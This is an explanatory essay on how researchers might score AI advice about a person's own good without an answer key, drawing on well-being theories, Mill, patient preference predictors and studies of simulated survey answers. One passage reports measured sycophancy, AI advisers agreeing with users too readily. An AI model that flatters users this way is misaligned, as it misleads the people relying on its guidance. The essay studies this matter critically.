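# How to score judgments about a person's good when there is no ground truth

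## Judging what is good for someone when there is no answer key

Researchers who study AI advice ask whether AI systems give people good guidance about their own lives, such as whether to take a job, leave a partner or move to another city. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, sorted roughly 639,000 conversations and found that about 6% asked what the person should do in their own life. About 26% of those concerned work and careers. Nobody has an answer key for questions like these, so researchers score the answers by the agreement of experts or of a crowd, by what the person thinks of the advice, or by a later measurement of mood, health or satisfaction. A person's good is what makes their life go better for them, and the choice of measure matters a great deal for whether a high score could show that an AI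 knows a person's good better than that person does.

Maya, a hypothetical 34-year-old nurse, wants to leave her job and retrain. She has talked to the same AI system for years, and it has access to what she wrote after bad night shifts, how much she has saved, and which courses she started and dropped. It advises her to stay, and she does, somewhat reluctantly.

Three career counsellors read Maya's file, and two would have given the same advice as the AI, so it scores two thirds on agreement with experts. A thousand strangers read her story on a forum and 700 tell her to go, which gives the AI's advice to stay a score of 30%. A year later Maya is glad she stayed, so by her own verdict the advice was right. But on well-being questionnaires filled in before and after, her satisfaction with her life fell from 7 to 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, and a researcher who scores advice by that change would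 mark it wrong.

One piece of advice can therefore get four marks without anyone making a mistake. An adviser can also easily answer a different question by accident. A counsellor might tell Maya to stay because the ward is short of nurses. That could be an excellent moral reason, but it concerns the patients' good rather than Maya's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* makes the same distinction about giving to charity, which may be morally good and good for the recipients, while it remains an open question whether it is good for the giver.

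### What an answer key does

Some judgments, such as the reading of a medical scan, can be checked against later evidence. In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. A radiologist or an AI reads an MRI scan and reports whether the disease is there. A surgeon may later look inside the abdomen and remove a piece of tissue, and a pathologist's examination of it usually shows whether the reading was right.

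The tissue result serves as ground truth, an accepted correct answer that is established independently of the judges and that a researcher can use to mark their judgments. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) similarly defines ground truth as information that objective, empirical evidence shows to be true. It also records a looser use in AI, where the term means the training data from which an algorithm learns. The looser use causes trouble because it allows expert opinions to be called ground truth without evidence that they are correct.

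Medicine has more careful vocabulary. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al.), a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. A gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. For Maya, even "best available method" is too strong, since people dispute which method is best. In her case, a standard is whatever a study uses in place of ground truth to mark a judgment right or wrong.

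Surgical diagnosis can also be wrong. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The problem with the 'truth'*, describe lesions that surgeons cannot see because scar tissue covers them, and endometriosis that pathologists found in tissue that looked normal. Surgeons also operate mainly on patients who probably have the disease, which skews the data. Recent clinical guidelines no longer name surgery as the gold standard. Still, whether a lesion is present is a matter of fact, so a better method can reveal the errors of a worse one. In dentistry, when someone labels inflamed tooth roots by reading the same images that the AI reads, the labels can catch as little as 27% of the disease that microscopy finds, according to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*. An AI could agree perfectly with such labels and still miss most of the disease.

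Researchers learned this only because they had the microscope. Without an outside check, scoring can become circular. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on veterinary X-rays, criticises a study that treated the majority opinion of its readers as the correct answer and counted the AI under test as one of those readers. When the readers disagreed, neither surgery nor follow-up settled who was right. Maya's counsellors and the forum are in much the same position, because their opinions are used to score another opinion and no later test will show who was right.

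### Reliability and validity

Even without ground truth, some standards are better than others. The first thing to check is a standard's reliability, meaning how consistently it gives the same verdict when the same person applies it again or someone else does. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on measurement in psychology, distinguishes three forms of reliability: whether a person gives the same answer a week later, whether they give it when the question is worded differently, and whether their answers to several questions about the same thing are consistent with each other.

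Expert panels can disagree widely about what is good for someone. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. On this measure, 1 means perfect agreement, values near 0 mean almost none, and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most over suicide and self-harm, where one would most want agreement. Career counsellors might agree more, but if they don't, the AI's mark for its advice to Maya depends largely on who is on the panel.

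Validity is how well a standard measures what it is meant to measure. Low reliability limits how much validity a study can demonstrate. According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, the observed correlation between a measure and its target cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the ceiling is √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the target is measured without error. With the psychiatrists' best figure, 0.295, the ceiling is about 0.54. That is only a rough guide, because the formula treats disagreement as random error. Jafari and colleagues found that their raters differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and interviews linked these differences to different clinical philosophies. Adding raters would average out random error but would not resolve a disagreement about what makes a reply good.

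High reliability, however, does not guarantee that judgments are right. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, notes that a test can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its target. For example, if the members of a forum told every unhappy nurse to resign, regardless of the details, their advice would be perfectly reliable but could be wrong for some of the nurses.

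AI researchers have often been careless about validity, even when measuring easier targets. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Of the articles that defined their target, 47.8% used a contested definition.

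Psychologists have long had ways to argue that a test is valid when nobody can check its target directly, as with personality. They ask whether the test covers the whole of its subject, whether it correlates with tests of similar things and not with tests of different ones, and whether it predicts later behaviour. These checks also apply to well-being, but they require an initial value judgment. *Who is the expert on your well-being?*, an Oxford University Press essay, argues that a scientist who accepts answers to life-satisfaction questionnaires as valid signs of well-being must already hold that it is good for a person to find that her life lives up to an ideal she has adopted. Someone with no special training can reasonably dispute that. So whether 6 out of 10 is bad news about Maya depends partly on what one thinks is good for her.

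### Three theories of a person's good

Philosophers usually sort theories of what is good for a person into three families. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) set out the now-standard version.

Hedonism holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, the natural standard for Maya is a measured outcome, namely how she feels, hour by hour, over the years that follow. A diary of her moods would measure this better than her opinion of her career. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone the lifelong illusion of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. Many people would refuse to plug in, and they conclude that more matters to a life than how it feels from the inside. Hedonists reply that such intuitions may be unreliable, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia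 of Philosophy, philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one case.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. What they want must actually happen, and it isn't enough for them to believe that it has. Different versions of the theory imply different standards.

The simplest version counts present desires, so the natural standard is present approval, measured by asking Maya what she wants today or recording which advice she chooses. But an adolescent in a rage at his mother may, for a minute, want to fire the gun he is holding to his own head, and it is hard to believe that this would be best for him. Adding up desires over a whole life also has implausible results. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the user, every morning, with a powerful desire for another dose, which is always available. If each satisfied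 desire counts separately, the addiction makes the user's life go better, which seems absurd. Parfit therefore prefers to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole.

When Maya says a year later that staying was right, she is reporting something close to a global preference. Her answer to a life-satisfaction question is also close to one. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories of well-being are indistinguishable from global desire theories. If so, the drop in Maya's score from 7 to 6 is not direct evidence that she feels worse, and a researcher who reads the scale as a measure of pleasure has matched it to the wrong theory.

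Another version goes by what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts. The example that supports it is a young monk, an orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. He may leave to work as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life is like. His actual preference seems a poor guide to his good. Maya may be in a milder form of the same position, since she has never worked outside nursing. This version makes informed endorsement the natural standard, although no one can look up what a fully informed Maya would say. A difficult case for it is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be best for her. Others take the example as proof that even an informed person can want something that isn't best for them.

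Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. If there is such a list, people who have thought hard about it might apply it to Maya better than she does, so this theory seems to support expert judgment more than the others do. It also supports using measured outcomes such as health, provided that they are on the list. But it is hard to decide what belongs on the list, and two panels that consistently applied different lists could give Maya opposite advice. *Defining Well-Being*, by Carter, Gordon and colleagues, objects that existing lists lack a principled way to include some items and exclude others. It proposes grounding the list in the proper functioning of human capacities (physical, emotional, cognitive, social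 and moral).

Critics also find it elitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only if they also enjoy or want them. To score the AI's advice, a hybrid theorist would need both the experts' verdict and Maya's.

The theories disagree about the role of Maya's attitudes. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, subjective theories hold that something is good for a person only if they have a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under idealised conditions. Objective theories deny this. If a subjective theory is true, Maya's actual or idealised attitudes help to make staying good or bad for her, which is one source of the idea that her judgment is final. A counsellor's or a stranger's attitudes don't have that role on any of these theories. Experts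 and crowds can provide evidence about what is good for Maya, and their agreement is worth only as much as that evidence.

### What "no ground truth" can mean

The phrase "no ground truth" covers at least three situations, which have different consequences for an AI that disagrees with Maya. Researchers often use the phrase without saying which one they mean.

There may be no fact about which option is better for Maya. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, includes a similar dilemma. A finance executive with a partner and two children is offered a prestigious art residency and must quit immediately to take it. Accepting would serve self-direction and staying would serve security, and the study gives reasons for both. If nothing determines how much security a given amount of self-direction is worth, there may be no better choice for the executive.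 *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) raises a related problem for ratings of AI output. When the criteria are ambiguous, or raters disagree on principle, there may be no single correct label. Evaluators who still combine the ratings into one label and use it to choose an automated judge can end up with one that performs up to 34% worse than a judge they could have picked by other methods. If Maya's dilemma also has no single correct answer, the AI cannot know better than she does, and a high score would measure only agreement.

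Or there may be a fact that nobody can observe. Maya's satisfaction fell by a point in the year she stayed in nursing, but it might have fallen by three had she left, and no one can check. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI advice to investors and extends the point to career coaching. Investment results take months to arrive, sound decisions regularly turn out badly, and nobody sees how the alternative would have gone. The paper proposes grading the process, so that a well-argued trade that lost money scores higher than an impulsive one that made money. This is sensible, but someone must then decide what counts as a sound argument for staying in nursing.

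Studies of groups solve part of this problem. Researchers could follow thousands of nurses and compare those who left with those who stayed, accounting for how the two groups differed beforehand. The result would describe nurses of a certain kind, but according to the Oxford University Press essay, each person belongs to many kinds at once, and studies rarely cover the combination. Even so, there is a fact about how the year nobody saw would have gone, and the AI could know it better than Maya does, though the evidence for that would have to be indirect.

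The remaining possibility is that the fact depends on the person's own attitudes. If staying is good for Maya because of what she wants for her life, there is still a fact about what is good for her. But it isn't ground truth as defined, because it depends on one of the judges. It also matters which attitudes count, and when. Parfit imagines choosing to stay at home with *King Lear* instead of going to a party. He never regrets staying in, but he would never have regretted going to the party either. If lack of regret showed which evening was better, each would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. So he compares the preferences he would have had in each case, and how strong they would have been. If someone would be only mildly glad to have gone out but very glad to have stayed in, the evening at home is better for them.

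In Maya's case, her gladness a year later is only half of the comparison, because she might have been even gladder studying something else. So a fact that depends on someone's attitudes can also be hidden, and researchers will often face both problems together.

### Four claims about the same advice

When an AI scores well on one of these standards, people reporting the result tend to conflate four claims of very different strength.

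One is that people like the advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships every day for five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier sessions or drew on a survey they had filled in, and others used a version with no information about them. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had personal information. Maya's trust in a system she has used for years could have grown the same way, whatever the quality of its advice.

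Another is that the advice matches what good advisers would give, or pleases them. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared AI replies with highly rated comments on posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Raters who did not know the sources ranked the AI replies higher, and by a wider margin when they considered likely long-term benefit. The raters were people such as teachers, fitness coaches, human-resources staff and counsellors. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they may not technically be. They also wrote their own rating questions because they found no validated framework for everyday advice. The study is decent evidence that the replies impress people who give advice for a living, but the raters were only predicting long-term benefit, and the study did not measure what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

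The claim that the AI knows better than the person is stronger still. It needs evidence that when the two recommend different things, the AI is right more often than the person. Willingness to disagree is not enough. Anthropic measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people too readily, and found it in 9% of guidance conversations. One of its examples of what Claude should avoid is telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan sounds like the right call. A less sycophantic model will presumably contradict people like Maya more often, but it may not be right when it does. Anthropic itself counts what good guidance means and how to measure it among the open questions.

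The last claim is that the AI may decide for the person. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) includes a test scenario that could describe Maya on a worse day. After a bad day at work, a user with little in savings and no other job lined up asks for a resignation letter, effective immediately. The AI can either write the letter at once or first go through savings, health insurance and the possibility of leave, then help with whatever the user decides. The argument for writing it at once is partly that the user knows their own situation better than the AI does, which uses a claim about knowledge in place of a claim about rights. These claims are easy to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no theory of well-being has direct moral implications by itself, and that someone can hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people while strictly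 opposing paternalism. Such a person could agree with the AI about what was good for Maya and still insist that it write the letter when she asked.

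## Whether a person can be wrong about their own good

If Maya cannot be wrong about what is good for her, no AI can know it better than she does. Almost everyone agrees that she can be wrong about parts of it, such as what a course costs. It is less obvious that she could be wrong to prefer an ambitious life to a quiet one. People who say that she knows best may mean that she cannot be wrong, or only that she is a better judge of her own good than anyone else, in which case she could still be corrected.

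If Maya has constitutive authority, her attitudes make something good for her, just as naming her cat Biscuit makes that its name. She therefore cannot be mistaken about whether it is good for her. If she has evidential authority, she is usually the best-informed judge of her own good, but she can be mistaken. Similarly, she is the best witness to how well she slept last night, but a recording could prove her wrong.

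In a well-known argument, the philosopher Peter Railton ties people's good to their attitudes. He thought an account of someone's good would be alienated from them if that good had no power to attract them, even when they were well informed and thinking clearly. If Maya would never care about a career, whatever she learned about it, it seems odd to insist that it is best for her. But the argument shows only that her attitudes must play some part in determining what is good for her. She could still misjudge which career she would care about if she knew more.

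### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of letting people run their own lives. Mill opposed compulsion, by law or by public opinion, in matters that mainly concern the person themselves. His argument about who judges best goes roughly like this:

1. People care more about their own well-being than others do. Except where there is a strong personal attachment, other people's interest in it is trifling by comparison.
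2. People have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has.
3. When society overrules someone, it relies on general presumptions about people. These may be false, and even true ones may not fit the case.
4. Society will therefore probably interfere in the wrong way and in the wrong place.
5. The mistakes people make after hearing advice and warnings do less harm than letting others force them into what those others consider good.
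6. Others may therefore advise someone, and even press advice on them, but the person should have the final say.

Mill's argument supports only evidential authority, since nothing in it makes anyone infallible. The second premise compares how much different people know, which presupposes that there is something to know, and the fifth explicitly allows for mistakes. Mill was also a hedonist of sorts, and he thought that people who had experienced only one of two pleasures were poor judges of which was better. He comes closest to constitutive authority in another chapter, where he writes that a person's own way of laying out their life is best "because it is his own mode". That gives choosing for oneself value in itself, but someone who has chosen for herself may still have chosen the worse of two lives.

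Evidential authority rests on facts that can change. Mill had in mind legislators and disapproving neighbours, who knew little about the people they wanted to correct. An AI that has read years of Maya's messages and seen her savings can draw on more than general presumptions, although it still lacks whatever she never typed. The premise about caring is harder for an AI to overcome. Maya has a reason to think hard about the result because she has to live with it. The AI doesn't have to live with it, and the company that runs the AI may profit from keeping her talking. The fifth premise concerns force, so it could hold even if the AI knew more than she did about everything else.

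### Four kinds of error

Maya might have her facts wrong, for instance by thinking that retraining takes two years when it takes four. Mill gives the example of a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks an officer may pull him back without infringing his liberty, since he does not want to fall into the river.

She might also misjudge her own reactions, expecting the relief of leaving the ward to last for years when it will fade within months.

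Or she might choose a poor means to her ends. Suppose she wants to leave nursing to have her evenings free, but newcomers to the other profession work mostly in the evenings. She could know both facts without having connected them.

Finally, her ends might be mistaken. If she wants to retrain mainly to impress her sister, an objective list theorist can say that impressing her sister is not worth four years of her life, however much she wants it. More serious examples involve people who have adapted to hardship. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to want very little, and that their contentment is poor evidence that having little is good for them.

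A subjectivist, for whom Maya's good depends on her attitudes, can easily admit the first three kinds of error, because errors about facts, reactions and means leave her ends as they are and only stop her from achieving them. Errors about ends are harder for a subjectivist to admit. A subjectivist who counts only present desires cannot say that Maya's most basic ends are wrong, but can say that she has misread them if she thinks she wants a new profession and really wants to get away from one ward manager. Subjectivists who go by what she would want if she were fully informed can also call some of her present ends mistaken.

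Constitutive authority therefore covers much less than people tend to assume. An AI could know better than Maya how long the course takes, or notice that her plan will leave her without the evenings she wants, and any sensible subjectivist could accept this. An AI that told her to want something else entirely would be making a much bigger claim. Whether it could be right depends on which theory of well-being is true, and data about Maya can't settle that.

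### Present approval as the answer key

Present approval is the easiest standard to apply, because a researcher only has to ask the person. But it can never score an AI above the person. Suppose a study records what 100 people in Maya's position choose, and scores an AI by how often it picks the same option. The people score 100%, because the study treats their own choices as the correct answers. If the AI picks a different option in 20 cases, it scores 80%, even if all 20 people were about to make a terrible mistake. It can match the people's score only by agreeing with every one of them.

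Deciding first whether people can be wrong about their own good does not fix a score that uses their choices as the answer key. If people have constitutive authority, meaning their choice determines what is good for them, the key is correct and the AI can at best match it. If they have only evidential authority, meaning their choice is evidence of what is good for them, some answers in the key may be wrong, and the AI loses marks whenever it is right about those. The score can still rank the AI against other people trying to guess the same choices, which is useful in medicine.

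### Predicting what patients would choose

When a patient is in a coma or has severe dementia, doctors often turn to a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Ethicists call this substituted judgment. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts it with the best-interests approach, which aims at the patient's overall well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim that this decision should be followed. Studies of accuracy address only the factual question.

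Researchers cannot directly check what a patient who has lost capacity would have wanted. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Patients may have left no record of their wishes, and nobody can ask them once they lose capacity. Those who die cannot confirm the decision afterwards, and those who recover may have changed so much that their answer no longer shows what they would have said before.

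To test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, researchers put hypothetical cases to patients who can still decide for themselves. In one, patients imagine that a major stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months they look unlikely to recover. They say whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops, and a surrogate separately predicts their answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by default, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

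Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. Surveys had shown that most Americans would not want doctors to keep them alive if they could never again reason, remember or communicate. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of regaining these abilities, and would refuse it otherwise. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios, which were probably easier to predict than average. The surrogates' knowledge of the patients gave them no advantage over a rule based on what most Americans want.

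Machine learning models have since predicted people's treatment preferences more accurately than families do, though by less than one might expect. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information typical of health records, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

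Earp and his co-authors want to go further and fine-tune a language model on a patient's own data. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. That figure is less impressive if nearly everyone gave the same answers, since they would have been easy to guess. The system also shows users which values drive each recommendation and points out tensions between those values. If participants saw this reasoning before they answered, it may have persuaded some of them to agree.

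Patients' answers can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A predictor could match what someone says at home and still miss what the same person would want in intensive care. These studies are good evidence that a computer can predict a patient's stated choice about as well as a spouse can, and sometimes better. They cannot show that it can identify what is good for the patient better than the patient can, because they score its predictions against the patient's own answers.

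### Simulating a person's answers

Other researchers have used language models to imitate particular people across hundreds of questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used the interviews to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The participants took the survey again two weeks later so that the model's accuracy could be compared with their own consistency.

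| How the answer was predicted | Share matching the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics alone | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The same material, with a model fine-tuned on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Asking people a question again predicts their original answer 20.2 percentage points more accurately than guessing the most common answer. The simulation that used both interview and survey closed about two thirds of that gap, so it captured a lot of information about individuals. That information helped predict what else people would say, but not what they would choose with real money at stake. In five economic games, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics alone, against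 0.21 for the participants' own repeat choices. Leaving a job may well be more like the games than the survey.

An AI can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other, so the person's own consistency is a benchmark rather than a ceiling. Suppose someone asks Maya on many different days whether she would rather stay in nursing, and she says yes on 80% of them, depending on how her shift went. The chance that two of her answers agree, which is her retest score, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An AI that always predicts yes will match 80% of her answers, which is 12 points higher.

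Whether or not such an AI would know Maya's good better than she does, it would be a better guide to her settled preference than her answer on any one day. That should interest a subjectivist who thinks settled preferences determine her good. But someone would first have to decide that her usual answer counts and the one she gives after a bad shift does not. Present approval gives no reason to favor either answer, because she meant both when she gave them.

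A model can also be highly accurate without having learned much about anyone in particular. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions, participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts the baseline simulations built from these data at 71.7%, or about 87.7% of that benchmark. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which used the same dataset to predict 164 outcomes, found an accuracy of 0.748 when random guessing achieved 0.629. The model was not significantly more accurate when given a person's full data than when given only their demographics. The average correlation between the simulated and real answers, which measures how well the model predicts who will score higher than whom, was only 0.197. This correlation is a better measure than accuracy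 of whether a system knows Maya in particular, rather than nurses in their thirties.

### Ratings of advice

Present approval can also be a rating. An AI can then do better than tie, because Maya might rate its advice above her original plan. But by then she has come to agree with the advice, and her rating does not show whether she was right to change her mind.

Most surveys do not compare the AI with the person. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* covers a poll of 2,000 British adults that the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released in October 2026. About 21% used chatbots for personal guidance. Of those users, 54% found AI more helpful than their family and friends, and 30% found the two equally helpful. The 54% is roughly one in nine of all the adults polled. People who had tried AI and disliked it may well have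 stopped using it. Regular users are also not neutral judges, because of the effect of repeated exposure that Akbulut and colleagues found.

AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports a poll of British adults on what they would do if an AI tool contradicted a free, independent advice service. Some 47% would follow the advice service and 12% the AI. AdviceUK represents such services and has an interest in the result, and the poll dealt largely with problems such as housing, benefits and debt. This differs sharply from the previous poll's result, but the questions were different and the answers are compatible. Someone can find a chatbot more helpful than their brother, perhaps because it is patient and available at any hour, and still trust a trained adviser over it when the two conflict. Neither poll included a question about whether the AI had been right when it disagreed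 with the user, and people who approve at first can change their minds after living with a decision.

### When outsiders know someone better

Researchers can show that an outsider's judgment is more accurate than a person's self-report only by comparing both with a separate measure. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities and collected ratings of them from friends and strangers. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests, and she compared all the ratings with the results. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, which are hard for others to see. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, where vanity or modesty can bias self-ratings. All three groups judged traits related to extraversion about equally well.

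Mill's premise about knowledge therefore holds for only some subjects. It holds best for feelings, which he mentioned specifically. Maya probably knows better than her friends how anxious night shifts make her, but they may have a better idea of whether she would pass the exams.

A few years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used a computer model to predict people's personality scores from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The predictions correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.56, against 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. This comparison has the usual limit of using self-report as the answer key. The more relevant test used outside criteria such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's personality scores predicted some of these better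 than people's own scores did.

Later studies of language models have had mixed results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality from people's writing and found that most models' estimates stayed close to the population average. Their average error was often low, mainly because most people are near the average. GPT-4, by then an old model, was the clearest exception. Park and colleagues used interviews, surveys and a much newer model, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's own personality scores. The correlation was 0.73 for predictions from demographics and 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. Both studies scored the models against self-report, so neither could have shown that a model was more accurate than self-report.

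All of this research tested judgments about a trait, a behaviour or a state of health. Heavy drinking may be bad for someone, but predicting it doesn't show which of two jobs would be better for them. Trait judgments can still inform a judgment about a person's good. If an AI could predict better than Maya whether she would finish the course, it could correct a factual error in her plan. But it would still need to judge how much finishing would be worth to her, and no personality study has tested judgments of that kind.

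### Knowing better and having authority

If an AI knew Maya's good better than she does, should she do as it tells her? According to the philosopher Joseph Raz's influential normal justification thesis, someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by trying to work those reasons out for yourself. Such a directive is supposed to replace your own weighing of the reasons it covers. If you weigh it alongside them, you lose the benefit of having an authority.

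*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the same idea applied to belief, where philosophers call it the track-record argument. If an AI reliably outperforms you, mixing your judgment with its output will make you less accurate. Suppose Maya and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two options each, and the AI is right on 70 and Maya on 30. She gets 70 right if she always follows the AI, but should expect to get 50 if she overrules it at random half the time.

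But people overrule advice selectively. Suppose she overrules the AI only in 20 cases where she knows something it has not considered, and she is right in 15 of them. The AI is right in 65 of the other 80, so she gets 80 right in total, ten more than by following it blindly. This is one reason Lange rejects complete deference. He thinks a user should hold back or reconsider in any of four situations: the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly missed. The first situation applies to advice about how to live, because without an answer key nobody has been able to count how often an AI was right when it disagreed with people about their own good.

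Even a perfect track record might not confer authority. Stephen Darwall objected to Raz that being a better judge of someone's reasons does not give anyone the standing to command them. If Maya ignores an excellent savings plan, she may be foolish, but she has not disobeyed the person who drew it up and does not owe them an apology. The objection seems right about advisers, and it implies that the AI's expertise gives it no right to be obeyed. Raz's own account of authority excludes matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Choosing a career is probably one of these.

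Taking a decision away from someone can also change what is good for them. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, discusses Emma Bullock's argument that violating a person's sovereignty over their own life itself damages their well-being. If so, staying in nursing might be better for Maya if she chooses it and worse if someone makes her do it. The damage may not always be decisive. Croce describes a patient who gives bone marrow to a friend and asks not to hear about any side effects. The operation goes well, and the doctor, knowing the patient is a hypochondriac, tells him so anyway. Croce thinks the doctor is probably justified, but telling someone good news he did not ask for interferes with his life much less than choosing his job does.

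This question already arises in medicine. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) argues that preference predictors reopen the debate about overruling patients' considered preferences, possibly even when patients can still decide, although it does not recommend doing so. Families seem to have little trouble distinguishing whether a predictor is accurate from whether it should settle the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the use of predictors. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. A major theme was that the surrogate should determine how the decision is made, regardless of what the patient is predicted to want.

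## What a standard must do before it can rank an AI above the person

Without an answer key, any claim that an AI knows a person's good better than the person does has to rest on a standard. The argument has three steps:

1. Standard S tracks the person's good.
2. The AI scores higher on S than the person does.
3. So the AI knows the person's good better than the person does.

S could be a panel of career counsellors, a vote on a forum or a well-being questionnaire. In each case, the first two statements can be true and the third false. Suppose the counsellors are right about three nurses in four. An AI that has learned to imitate counsellors could score higher than Maya when they are the judges, because it repeats their mistakes along with their good advice, and still know less than she does about what is good for her.

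### Six conditions

To make the conclusion credible, a study has to meet some further conditions:

1. It scores the person as well as the AI, on the same question and with the same information.
2. The standard's errors are independent of the AI's errors and of the person's.
3. The standard can go against the person.
4. The AI cannot change the standard's verdict by influencing people.
5. The AI beats a simple rule applied to everyone.
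6. The AI's lead holds up in disagreement cases, where it and the person recommend different things.

A standard has to score the person as well as the AI, but researchers often leave the person out. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that evaluations usually estimate a model's accuracy but not people's, which leaves any claim of superhuman performance without a basis. Research on advice has the same gap. Kumar and colleagues compared AI replies with comments from a Reddit forum, but not with what the people asking for help already planned to do. In Maya's case, a researcher would have to write down Maya's plan before she heard the AI's advice, then score the plan and the advice against the same standard.

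Unequal information can also produce a gap in scores. If the AI has read the prospectus for Maya's course and she hasn't, it may well score higher, and giving her the prospectus might remove the difference. In that case, the AI knew more about the course but may have been no better at judging what the course was worth to her.

If judgments about Maya's good are scored by her present approval, an AI can never rank above her, because the standard always agrees with her. Counsellors' opinions, crowds' opinions and questionnaire results can all contradict her, so scoring by any of them at least makes it possible for the AI to rank higher.

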